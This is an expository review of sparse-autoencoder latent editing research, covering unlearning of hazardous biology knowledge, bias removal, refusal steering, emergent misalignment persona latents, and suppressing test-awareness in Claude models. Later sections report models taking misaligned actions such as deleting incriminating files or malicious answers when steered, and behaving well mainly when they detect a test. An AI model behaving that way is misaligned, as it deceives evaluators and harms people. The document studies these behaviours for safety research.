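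An experiment without a trained mask could distinguish the two readings. Researchers would use labels alone to choose a few latents that should carry, say, a city's continent, then swap only those latents and check whether the answer changed as predicted. They would do the same with neurons and with latents from fully frozen SAEs, and use supervised directions to confirm that the fact can be changed at that layer. Provided the supervised directions worked, the earlier tests were too weak if trained latents clearly outperformed both the neurons and the frozen-SAE latents, and SAE training had added little causal information if they did no better.

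Researchers could also check the tests on a small transformer built to compute its answers through known directions. A good editing test should give a dictionary of those directions a higher score than a random dictionary. If it didn't, researchers could learn nothing about a trained SAE from a tie between it and a random SAE on that test.

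## Removing knowledge by clamping latents

If a model's knowledge of a subject passes through a few latents, suppressing them should remove that knowledge and leave the model's other abilities intact. Researchers have tried this as a method of unlearning, which means selectively removing knowledge from a trained model. The aim is often safety, for example to stop a chatbot from helping with biological weapons. The experiments also provide evidence about whether the model uses the suppressed latents.

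### Two measures of unlearning

An unlearning experiment measures accuracy on the target subject, which should fall, and accuracy on everything else, which should not. For the target subject, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Each has four options, so a model without the tested knowledge should score about 25%. WMDP also includes "forget" texts on hazardous topics and "retain" texts on harmless topics in the same field.

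The second score usually comes from MMLU, the general knowledge test used in the bias-steering experiments, and often covers just a few unrelated subjects, such as history and geography. Because MMLU uses the same multiple-choice format as the first test, it also shows whether an edit has merely damaged the model's ability to answer such questions.

WMDP accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. They also identified 172 biology questions that gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, the model still picked the right option in every order when they removed the question from the prompt.

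### Choosing latents by firing rate

Farrell and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to unlearn a subject with SAE latents. They tested only questions that the unedited model got right in every order, because a lucky guess says nothing about what the model knows. Their main selection rule has three steps:

1. Measure how often each latent fires on WMDP's hazardous biology texts and on ordinary Wikipedia text.
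2. Discard latents that fire on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, for example 1%.
3. Rank the remaining latents by how often they fire on the hazardous texts, and keep the top 10, 20 or 50.

While the model runs, they clamp each chosen latent to a fixed negative value wherever it fires and leave it alone elsewhere.

They first studied a single latent, number 9163 in layer 9 of gemma-2b-it. It fires on text about evolution, mutation and adaptation, and its maximum activation on the WMDP text they sampled was 10.88. On one question about a similar topic, the latent fired mainly on the correct option, A, and the unedited model gave A a probability above 0.99.

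Clamping the latent to 0 made no noticeable difference, and clamping it to −5 made very little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall and that of C rose. At about −20, the model gave C a probability above 0.99. Predictions on ordinary web text hardly worsened, and accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions dropped only when the clamp went below −30.

For comparison, the team clamped randomly chosen latents that also fired on this question. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but caused large side effects. Only biology-related latents changed the answer with few side effects. This suggests that the result depends on which latent is clamped and not only on the size of the edit, although the team gave no counts.

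Farrell and colleagues concluded that zero-ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary, citing the single-latent case as evidence. They don't explain why removing the latent failed, but the earlier ablation studies suggest that other latents or the error term may carry the same information, or that the model may not rely on this latent for the question at all. Clamping to −20 works in either case because it does much more than remove the latent. At a token where the latent is at its maximum, the edit subtracts the latent's decoder direction almost three times as strongly as the latent had added it.

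The clamped model also doesn't seem to have lost the relevant knowledge, because it became almost certain of a wrong answer. A model without that knowledge should spread its probability over the four options. When the team reordered the options, the clamp made the model fail in 19 of the 24 orders. For other latents and questions, the number of orders in which it failed ranged from 2 to 24.

### Side effects compared with RMU

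Farrell and colleagues clamped several latents at once to remove more of the subject. They used a newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, with a GemmaScope SAE at layer 3. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the model's weights. RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those on harmless text close to their original values.

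Clamping and RMU could lower WMDP accuracy by similar amounts, but clamping did more damage on the MMLU questions. On web text, however, clamping ten latents increased the loss less than RMU did. The team judged that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before clamping could compete. But RMU's low scores came with an odd change in gemma-2b-it, which answered "A" to 62% of the questions after retraining, compared with 25% before.

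### Clamping only under a condition

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts wherever a chosen latent fires, even in a harmless sentence about evolution, which is probably one cause of the side effects. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to make the clamp act less often, using Gemma-2-2B and a GemmaScope SAE at layer 7. They chose latents by comparing hazardous biology texts with harmless biology texts instead of Wikipedia text. They dropped latents that fire on more than about 0.01% of tokens in the harmless texts and kept those that fire most often on the hazardous ones.

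They tested two versions. "Clamp Prime" acts only when a selected latent exceeds a threshold slightly above zero, and its best setting clamped five latents to −300. If any of ten selected latents exceeds 0.05, "Refusal Clamp" clamps a different latent to −500. Neuronpedia's automatic description links that latent to refusing requests.

To combine the two measures, they first calculated how much of the model's accuracy above guessing survives:

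R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

R cannot exceed 1 or fall below roughly 0. The combined score, which they call alignment, is:

alignment = R(MMLU) × (1 − R(WMDP))

For RMU, R(WMDP) is (0.315 − 0.25)/(0.586 − 0.25), or 0.19. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so R(MMLU) is 1 and the alignment is 0.81.

| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
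| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the best alignment by 0.016, but this gap may mean little because each row is the best of many settings. It also lowers the MMLU score the most. As Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours clamping. They trained RMU with Wikipedia as its harmless text, so RMU had no examples of harmless biology, whereas they chose their own latents by directly comparing harmful and harmless biology.

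The latent's label doesn't easily explain why Refusal Clamp works. If the latent stands for refusal, clamping it to a large negative value should make the model refuse less often. In a small test of resistance to adversarial prompts, the clamped model wrote gibberish, which suggests that the edit disrupts the model whenever the trigger fires.

### Guardrails that judge the whole prompt

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) decided whether to clamp for the whole prompt instead of for each token. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first computes each latent's average squared activation on hazardous text and on Wikipedia text. For biology, it keeps the latents in the top 5% by the ratio of the hazardous average to the Wikipedia average. From these, it selects those with the highest average on hazardous text, usually 10 to 20 latents.

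For each prompt x, it then calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents fires:

ρ(x) = tokens with a selected latent active / all tokens in x

The threshold is the value of ρ that 95% of the Wikipedia passages do not exceed. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If the selected latents fire on 2 tokens of a 40-token prompt, ρ is 5% and the model runs unchanged. If they fire on 12 tokens, ρ is 30%, and the method clamps each selected latent to a large negative value at every token, including tokens where it did not fire.

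The team tested this on gemma-2-2b-it with 522 WMDP biology questions that the model originally got right in every order of the answer choices. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy. The guardrails lowered WMDP accuracy from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' clamp.

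The improvement comes from both parts of the method. At equal clamping strengths, the new selection rule alone lowered WMDP accuracy by 8% more on average than the old one. Strong clamps still lowered MMLU accuracy when there was no prompt-level trigger, but adding the trigger kept it above 99%.

Muhamed and colleagues argue that squared activation is a good proxy for a latent's causal importance, and prove this under certain assumptions. Under those assumptions, the expected effect of zero-ablating a latent is:

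effect = (sensitivity of the output to the latent) × (average squared activation)

Sensitivity differs between latents, and the selection rule doesn't measure it. Suppose latent 1 has an average squared activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 1, and latent 2 has an average of 1 and a sensitivity of 9. Ablating latent 2 then has more than twice the effect, but the rule ranks latent 1 higher. Sensitivity cancels out in the ratio between hazardous and ordinary text, but not in the final ranking. The rule is therefore still observational and has the weaknesses that Guo and colleagues found in such scores.

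Choosing latents by their labels alone also worked well. The team picked 20 latents for biology and 20 for cybersecurity by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions, without using any hazardous texts. With a suitable threshold, the guardrails still did better than both RMU and the clamp from Farrell and colleagues. But the team had no ordinary text for setting the threshold in this test, so it tried a range of values and reported those that worked best.

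### Writing the suppression into the weights

A clamp is an extra step that runs alongside the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025) instead uses the latents to guide retraining. It first counts the tokens on which each latent fires in hazardous texts and in harmless texts from the same field, and selects the latents with the largest difference. It then keeps only those whose total activation on the hazardous texts, divided by their total on the harmless texts, exceeds a threshold. If a latent fires on 900 hazardous tokens and 100 harmless ones, with total activations of 2,700 and 150, the difference is 800 and the ratio is 18.

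They then train a small add-on to the weights with LoRA. The training lowers the chosen latents' activations on hazardous text and penalises any change in the model's activations on harmless text. A third loss term penalises such changes on 20 sentences about related topics, to keep the model's writing fluent.

The table compares the results for biology with those of RMU and ELM, another retraining method. Each cell gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B first and Gemma-2-2B second. Ordinary biology means MMLU's school and college biology questions. Fluency is a rating from 0 to 2 for text the model writes on biological topics.

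| Method | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.3% / 55.3% | 76.8% / 55.3% | 61.2% / 46.3% | 1.24 / 1.07 |
| CRISP | 30.9% / 29.7% | 74.1% / 54.5% | 60.3% / 46.3% | 0.77 / 0.92 |
| RMU | 34.5% / 27.8% | 67.8% / 48.8% | 59.5% / 42.8% | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| ELM | 41.4% / 27.8% | 62.2% / 40.5% | 55.3% / 35.8% | 0.25 / 0.14 |

CRISP damaged the models' knowledge of ordinary biology much less than the other two methods did. Ordinary biology is a harder test of side effects than history or geography, because the harmless questions are close in subject to the knowledge being removed. The team tried 200 settings per method and chose among them using a separate half of the questions, so the selection should not have inflated the scores. However, CRISP made Llama's writing on the subject clearly less fluent. On cybersecurity, which both models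 already knew less about, the methods differed less.

Most of the chosen latents had fitting labels, but two in Gemma-2-2B were labeled as relating to flowers and to financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues looked at more of the text on which these two fired and found passages on the target subject too. A search by label would have missed these latents, which were found using the counts. Suppressing such latents could also affect the model's writing about flowers or finance, unless the penalty on changes to harmless text prevents it.

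### Image models and later variants

Image generators offer a similar test, because a user can see whether a style or an object has disappeared from the pictures. In *SAeUron* (2025), Cywiński and Deja trained SAEs on a text-to-image model's activations and used selected latents to block concepts during generation. They report the best results at the time on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts from image models, and say the method slows generation by about 10%. The method was less accurate for concepts missing from the SAE's training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses supervised training to tie concepts more closely to latents, so that each concept is split across fewer of them.

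In *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) try to make the edit harder to bypass. They force a layer's output through a dictionary of fixed vectors and train the whole model to depend on it, so that removing the dictionary would hurt performance. To remove a topic, they delete the vectors that the model uses significantly more often on texts about it than on copies with the topic's words replaced. Because the copies keep the surrounding context the same, this comparison isolates the topic better than comparing hazardous text with Wikipedia.

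*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) again intervenes while the model runs, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs to make the removal more selective. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to inspect models after unlearning. It scores each latent by its average squared activation on hazardous text minus its average squared activation on ordinary text. Muhamed and colleagues' rule is similar but uses a ratio instead of a difference.

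### Hidden or removed

Clamping doesn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge remains in them, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledged. They argued that clamping could still be useful when people can access a model only through its developer's servers and cannot switch the clamp off.

Some traces of the knowledge remain even while the latents are clamped. Muhamed and colleagues also tried to remove a set of news articles and the Harry Potter books from models they had trained on them. The guardrails cut the score for answering questions about the texts by 98.5% for the news articles and 94.7% for the books, but the score for reproducing passages word for word fell by only about 44%. A measure of whether the model still reveals which texts it was trained on also stayed outside the acceptable range.

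They also trained models further on the target subject to see whether accuracy would return. RMU's effect wore off quickly. The guardrails lasted longer, especially when they were also active during the training, but they eventually weakened too. The extra training may have taught the models the answers again, so the rising scores don't prove that old knowledge resurfaced.

Methods that retrain the weights don't necessarily remove knowledge either. Shone and Dunlap, whose work on steering with neurons came up earlier, also examined published models that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they compared the probabilities that 23 models assigned to the full text of each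 answer, not just to its letter. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first more than half the time on questions that the models could answer before unlearning.

That study did not include clamping, because a published set of weights doesn't include a clamp. The six methods that 凤凰网 names all work by training, and CRISP is not one of them. The methods whose effects generalised best appear to have given the model something like a trigger, so that text about the subject sets off a disruption, which is also how a conditional clamp is designed to work.

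Other studies of unlearning also found that knowledge often survives:

- A 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, which the research training programme MATS lists among its fellows' work, recovered 88% of the original accuracy after unlearning.
- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that current unlearning fails after a small amount of hostile retraining.
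- Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) puts the highest recovery rate in that study at 84.3% of tests.

It is still unclear whether CRISP removes knowledge. The CRISP paper says that information may persist elsewhere in the model, and it leaves open how well the method resists attempts to extract it. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that edits to the weights often fail partly because they overlook the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors.

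A more specific reason for doubt is that CRISP trains the model to suppress the chosen latents, and a latent can stop firing while the information it tracked stays in place. In the earlier example, the encoder direction (1, −0.75) gives a reading of 2 on the activation (2.6, 0.8). If training changes the activation to (2.6, 3.5), the reading falls just below zero and the latent stops firing. But the first coordinate is still 2.6, and later layers can still use it.

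### What a clamp reveals about the latents

If the encoder detects the subject well, any sufficiently disruptive edit made when the latents fire could lower accuracy on that subject. A drop in accuracy after a clamp may therefore show only that the latents fire on the right text, which is the weakest of the three claims about a latent.

Farrell and colleagues tested this possibility by clamping randomly chosen latents whenever the biology latents were active. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less biology knowledge than clamping the biology latents themselves and did more damage to predictions on web text, so the biology latents' own directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random latents worked just as well. Refusal Clamp fits the second result, since the latent it changes has no known connection with biology. The two models also differed in their SAEs and in the layer the team edited,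 and it is unclear which of these differences was responsible.

The result in gemma-2-2b-it is reasonable evidence that the latents' directions have a specific effect on answers about biology, but not good evidence that the unedited model uses the latents. Large negative values never occur on real text, and clamping latent 9163 to zero, a more direct test of whether the model uses it, had no effect.

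Failures are also hard to interpret. Redundancy can hide the effect of clamping a latent to zero. If a strong clamp lowers MMLU scores, the latents may contribute to other subjects, or the edit may have done general damage.

A group ablation with matched random controls, like the one described earlier for the trigger-word task, would be more informative. If accuracy fell to chance only when the selected group was ablated, with the probabilities spread over the four options, the model would very likely need something in that group. CRISP comes closer to this test than clamping does, because it pushes the latents towards zero rather than far below it. But it does so by changing the weights, and other effects of those changes may cause the lost accuracy. To check, one could train a second model in the same way to silence unrelated latents that are equally active on the hazardous texts. If that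 model lost as much accuracy on WMDP, CRISP's success would be weak evidence about the latents it selected.

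## Removing behaviours by clamping latents

Researchers have also edited latents to change a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. They have used such edits to stop a classifier from relying on gender, to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests more often, and to check whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

### A classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues, who built the circuits for subject-verb agreement, also used latents to repair a biased classifier. It was meant to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got the profession right only 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

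The classifier was linear and used activations from Pythia-70M. The team's repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the circuit of latents that affect the classifier's answers on its training data. This circuit had 67 latents.
2. Have a person inspect each latent, using the text on which it fires and the tokens it affects most, and mark those that are irrelevant to the task. The team marked 55, including some that promote words associated with women.
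3. Zero-ablate the marked latents.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

SHIFT never uses biographies of male nurses or female professors, and the person doesn't need to know in advance that gender is the problem. The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender column. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

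| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data (the oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The latents the person chose worked at least as well as those chosen with the balanced data, which is good evidence that the labels were accurate. However, the person marked 55 of 67 latents, so they were mainly choosing which 12 to keep. Ablating a random 55 would have shown how much that choice mattered, but the team didn't include this comparison.

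The comparison with neurons is biased towards latents, because the team again counted single entries of activation vectors as neurons and removed only 55 of them, although its circuits had needed far more neurons than latents. The practical advantage of latents is more convincing, because the team had to abandon SHIFT with neurons when it could interpret almost none of them and so could not judge which to remove.

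*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three language models, using a different method to find the latents. Profession accuracy was similar to SHIFT's, and gender accuracy was again close to 50%.

### Automated tests of concept removal

SHIFT needs a person to inspect every latent, which is too slow for comparing many SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave this job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, Claude saw five passages on which the latent fires and five tokens it promotes, then rated how closely the latent related to each concept. Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with the team's own, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

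The SAE's score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

With Marks and colleagues' figures, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and removing the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

This test needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide, such as gender and profession. Karvonen and colleagues' second test, targeted probe perturbation, works on any texts sorted into classes. They train a probe for each class, ablate the latents that matter most to one probe, and compare how much accuracy that probe loses with how much the others lose. If its accuracy falls by 25 percentage points and the others' falls by 2, the ablation was fairly selective.

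On Gemma-2-2B, both tests clearly separated newer types of SAE from the older type that penalises total activation. Leaving out Claude's ratings changed little: scores with and without them had correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 on the two tests. On average, SAEs reached 85% of their final SHIFT score in the first 10% of training.

These tests say little about whether the language model uses the latents. The probe reads the SAE's output directly, so the model's later layers never run. A latent's importance to a probe with direction p is:

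importance = (d · p)(z_with − z_without)

Here d is the decoder direction, and the second factor is the difference in the latent's average activation between texts with and without the concept. A latent could score highly on both factors even if it had no effect on later layers. A good result shows that the SAE concentrates a concept in a few latents that can be removed without disturbing other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the tests only as part of a broader evaluation.

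### Making a model refuse more often

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested an edit meant to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse more unsafe requests. They gave the model one such request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and found that fewer than 100 latents fired on at least two tokens of its refusal.

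They then clamped candidates to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests. Five latents raised the refusal rate and others did not, so clamping just any latent doesn't have this effect. The strongest was latent 22373, which they clamped at every token while keeping the error term. The table compares clamping this latent with instructing the model to consider safety before it answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows the success rate of attacks that span several messages.

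| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 55.9% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 42.7% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.6% |
| Safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 29.4% |

The clamp makes the model refuse more requests in general, but doesn't make it better at recognising harm. The model refused unsafe requests 52 percentage points more often than safe ones without the clamp, and only 28 points more often with the clamp at 12.

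The loss of general ability does not seem to come from the steered model refusing benchmark questions, since O'Brien and colleagues found no such refusals. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it picked option C much more often than any other. To test whether the refusal latent was responsible, they clamped a latent for Western philosophy instead. This could lower the scores even more, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping a latent at a high value on every token, whatever the latent represents. In Llama-3.1-8B too, clamping a refusal latent raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

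This is good evidence that latent 22373 can cause refusals. The experiment doesn't show that Phi-3 Mini relies on it when it refuses by itself, because the team only turned the latent up. Zero-ablating it on requests that the model normally refuses would be a more direct test.

### Persona latents and misaligned answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI edited latents in both directions to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control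 people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and narrowed these down in stages:

1. They compared the latents' average activations on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and kept 1,000 candidates with large increases.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate, using an edit 40% as long as a typical activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
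3. They tested these at 15 strengths, chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten strongest latents.

Adding these latents' directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the retrained models. The most effective was latent 10, which the team called "toxic persona". It fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by telling it to play a character. Several of the other latents fire on sarcasm.

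General damage can't easily explain these results, because the latents had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. The case is stronger because the latents had already become more active in the misaligned models before anyone intervened. In the models the team compared, the increase in latent 10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

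Even so, when only 5% of the training examples were bad, latent 10's activation rose substantially but the resulting models still scored 0% for misalignment. The team therefore suggests using the latent as an early warning.

The subtraction is also weaker evidence of use than it may seem, because it removes a fixed amount at every token, even where the latent is inactive. Patching latent 10, by setting it in a retrained model to the values it had in the original GPT-4o, would be more informative. If that removed much of the misalignment, it would be good evidence that the retrained model uses the latent.

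Further training is a simpler option if the only goal is to remove the behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on secure code for just 35 steps, with four examples per step, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. They found the SAE most useful for suggesting hypotheses quickly. They described their case as relatively easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could measure it automatically, and could compare the model before and after brief training.

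### Suppressing signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved in those cases. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

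The researchers chose ten latents. Four had become more active on safety tests during training and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which latents fired when the model mentioned a test. They also made four directions by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on its opposite, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered against each of the 14 directions at every token.

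The main experiment used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions and mentioned being tested in over 80% of cases. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention being tested less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions, but with most directions it was 1–5% or stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

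As a control, the researchers steered against ten random latents with edits of the same length. These edits reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so the strongest effects are unlikely to be damage that any edit of that size would do. With 100 scenarios, however, a rate of 1% is a single action, so the weaker effects could easily be noise. The control matched the length of the edits but not how active the latents were in these scenarios.

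The effect also depended on the test. Suppression led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, where the model always mentioned being tested. It led to none on scenarios about financial crimes, where the model mentioned tests only 10% of the time.

Anthropic also checked whether the four latents from training were related to the model's behaviour without steering. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the latents' activations predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. The researchers concluded that the latents explain only a small part of the variation. This check is observational, but few steering studies look for any link with unedited behaviour.

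The increase in misaligned actions has other possible explanations. A direction might represent ethical concerns as well as recognition of tests, though the labels give no sign of this, or steering might impair the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for its misaligned responses. The researchers also chose the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled responses.

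### Newer audits without latents

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, using directions made from pairs of prompts instead of SAE latents. The controls were directions made from pairs with irrelevant meanings, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the direction that contrasts being tested with having a conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Suppressing the other directions or the controls had much smaller effects. In tests of research sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for crimes, misaligned actions stayed close to zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

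Those low rates are harder to interpret because the suppression was incomplete. In the blackmail test, the researchers used a tool that translates activations into text to look for signs that the model recognised the test without saying so. Steering made these signs less common, but they were still frequent.

The researchers still used SAE latents in this audit, but only to observe how the model changed during training. For instance, latents related to factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. Using prompt pairs for the interventions fits AxBench's finding that differences between group averages steer better than SAE latents. In the report on Claude Sonnet 5, also from 2026, Anthropic found that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

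### Silencing latents in robot controllers

Researchers have also tried to remove unwanted behaviour from models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Sometimes the robot's gripper closes on empty air, but the robot still moves to the destination and opens the gripper there. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination.

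They selected five latents that were more active in failures of this kind than in other failures or in successes. Each was tied to one region of the image, such as the gripper. They selected another five that were most active in successes. Like CRISP, their method retrains the model instead of clamping latents. The training lowers the first group's activations on failed runs and raises the second group's on successful runs.

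| Model and test | State hallucination, before → after | Success without hallucination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | 70.0% → 44.0% | 16.0% → 52.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40.0% → 22.9% | 39.0% → 52.4% |

Both tests are simulations. In 50 runs with a real robot arm, the share of successes without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

These are large practical gains, but the design doesn't show that they depend on the chosen latents. The only rival method was easy to beat, because it trained the model to avoid the movements it had made in failed runs, which almost eliminated its ability to do the tasks. The team also tried selecting latents without regard to image region, which worked less well but still cut the average rate of hallucination from 55.0% to 45.8%. The choice of latents seems to matter, but the experiment needs a version that trains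 on the same runs with equally active random latents. A comparison with ordinary training on the successful runs would also be useful.

### Selected cases and private dictionaries

Reports like these usually describe the latents that worked, which can exaggerate their effects. If none of 1,000 candidate latents has a real effect, but noise gives each a 1% chance of appearing to have one, about ten will look effective. Wang and colleagues also went from 1,000 candidates to ten, but chance is a poor explanation for their result because subtracting the same latents reduced misalignment in several retrained models. Selection could still have inflated the measured effects, since the team chose the latents with the same 44 questions it used to measure the misalignment score. Testing the final ten on new questions would give a less biased estimate.

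Selection matters less when a report includes the failures. Anthropic reported that suppressing some directions caused no misaligned actions and that one set of scenarios showed no effect, so readers can see that the strongest result was not typical.

Another problem is that some dictionaries are private. Marks and colleagues released their SAEs, so anyone can ablate a random 55 of the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit. Without access to the model's activations and the SAE, outside researchers can't run similar checks on GPT-4o or Claude, retrain the SAE with another seed to see whether the toxic persona latent reappears, or search for texts that contradict the latent's label.

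A selected case can still prove that an effect exists, however many other latents failed, if the latent changes a behaviour far more than matched random latents do and the result holds on new prompts. An auditor may need only one such latent to reveal a weakness in a safety test. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the test is sound, because the SAE may lack a suitable latent or the edit may leave other copies of the information in place.
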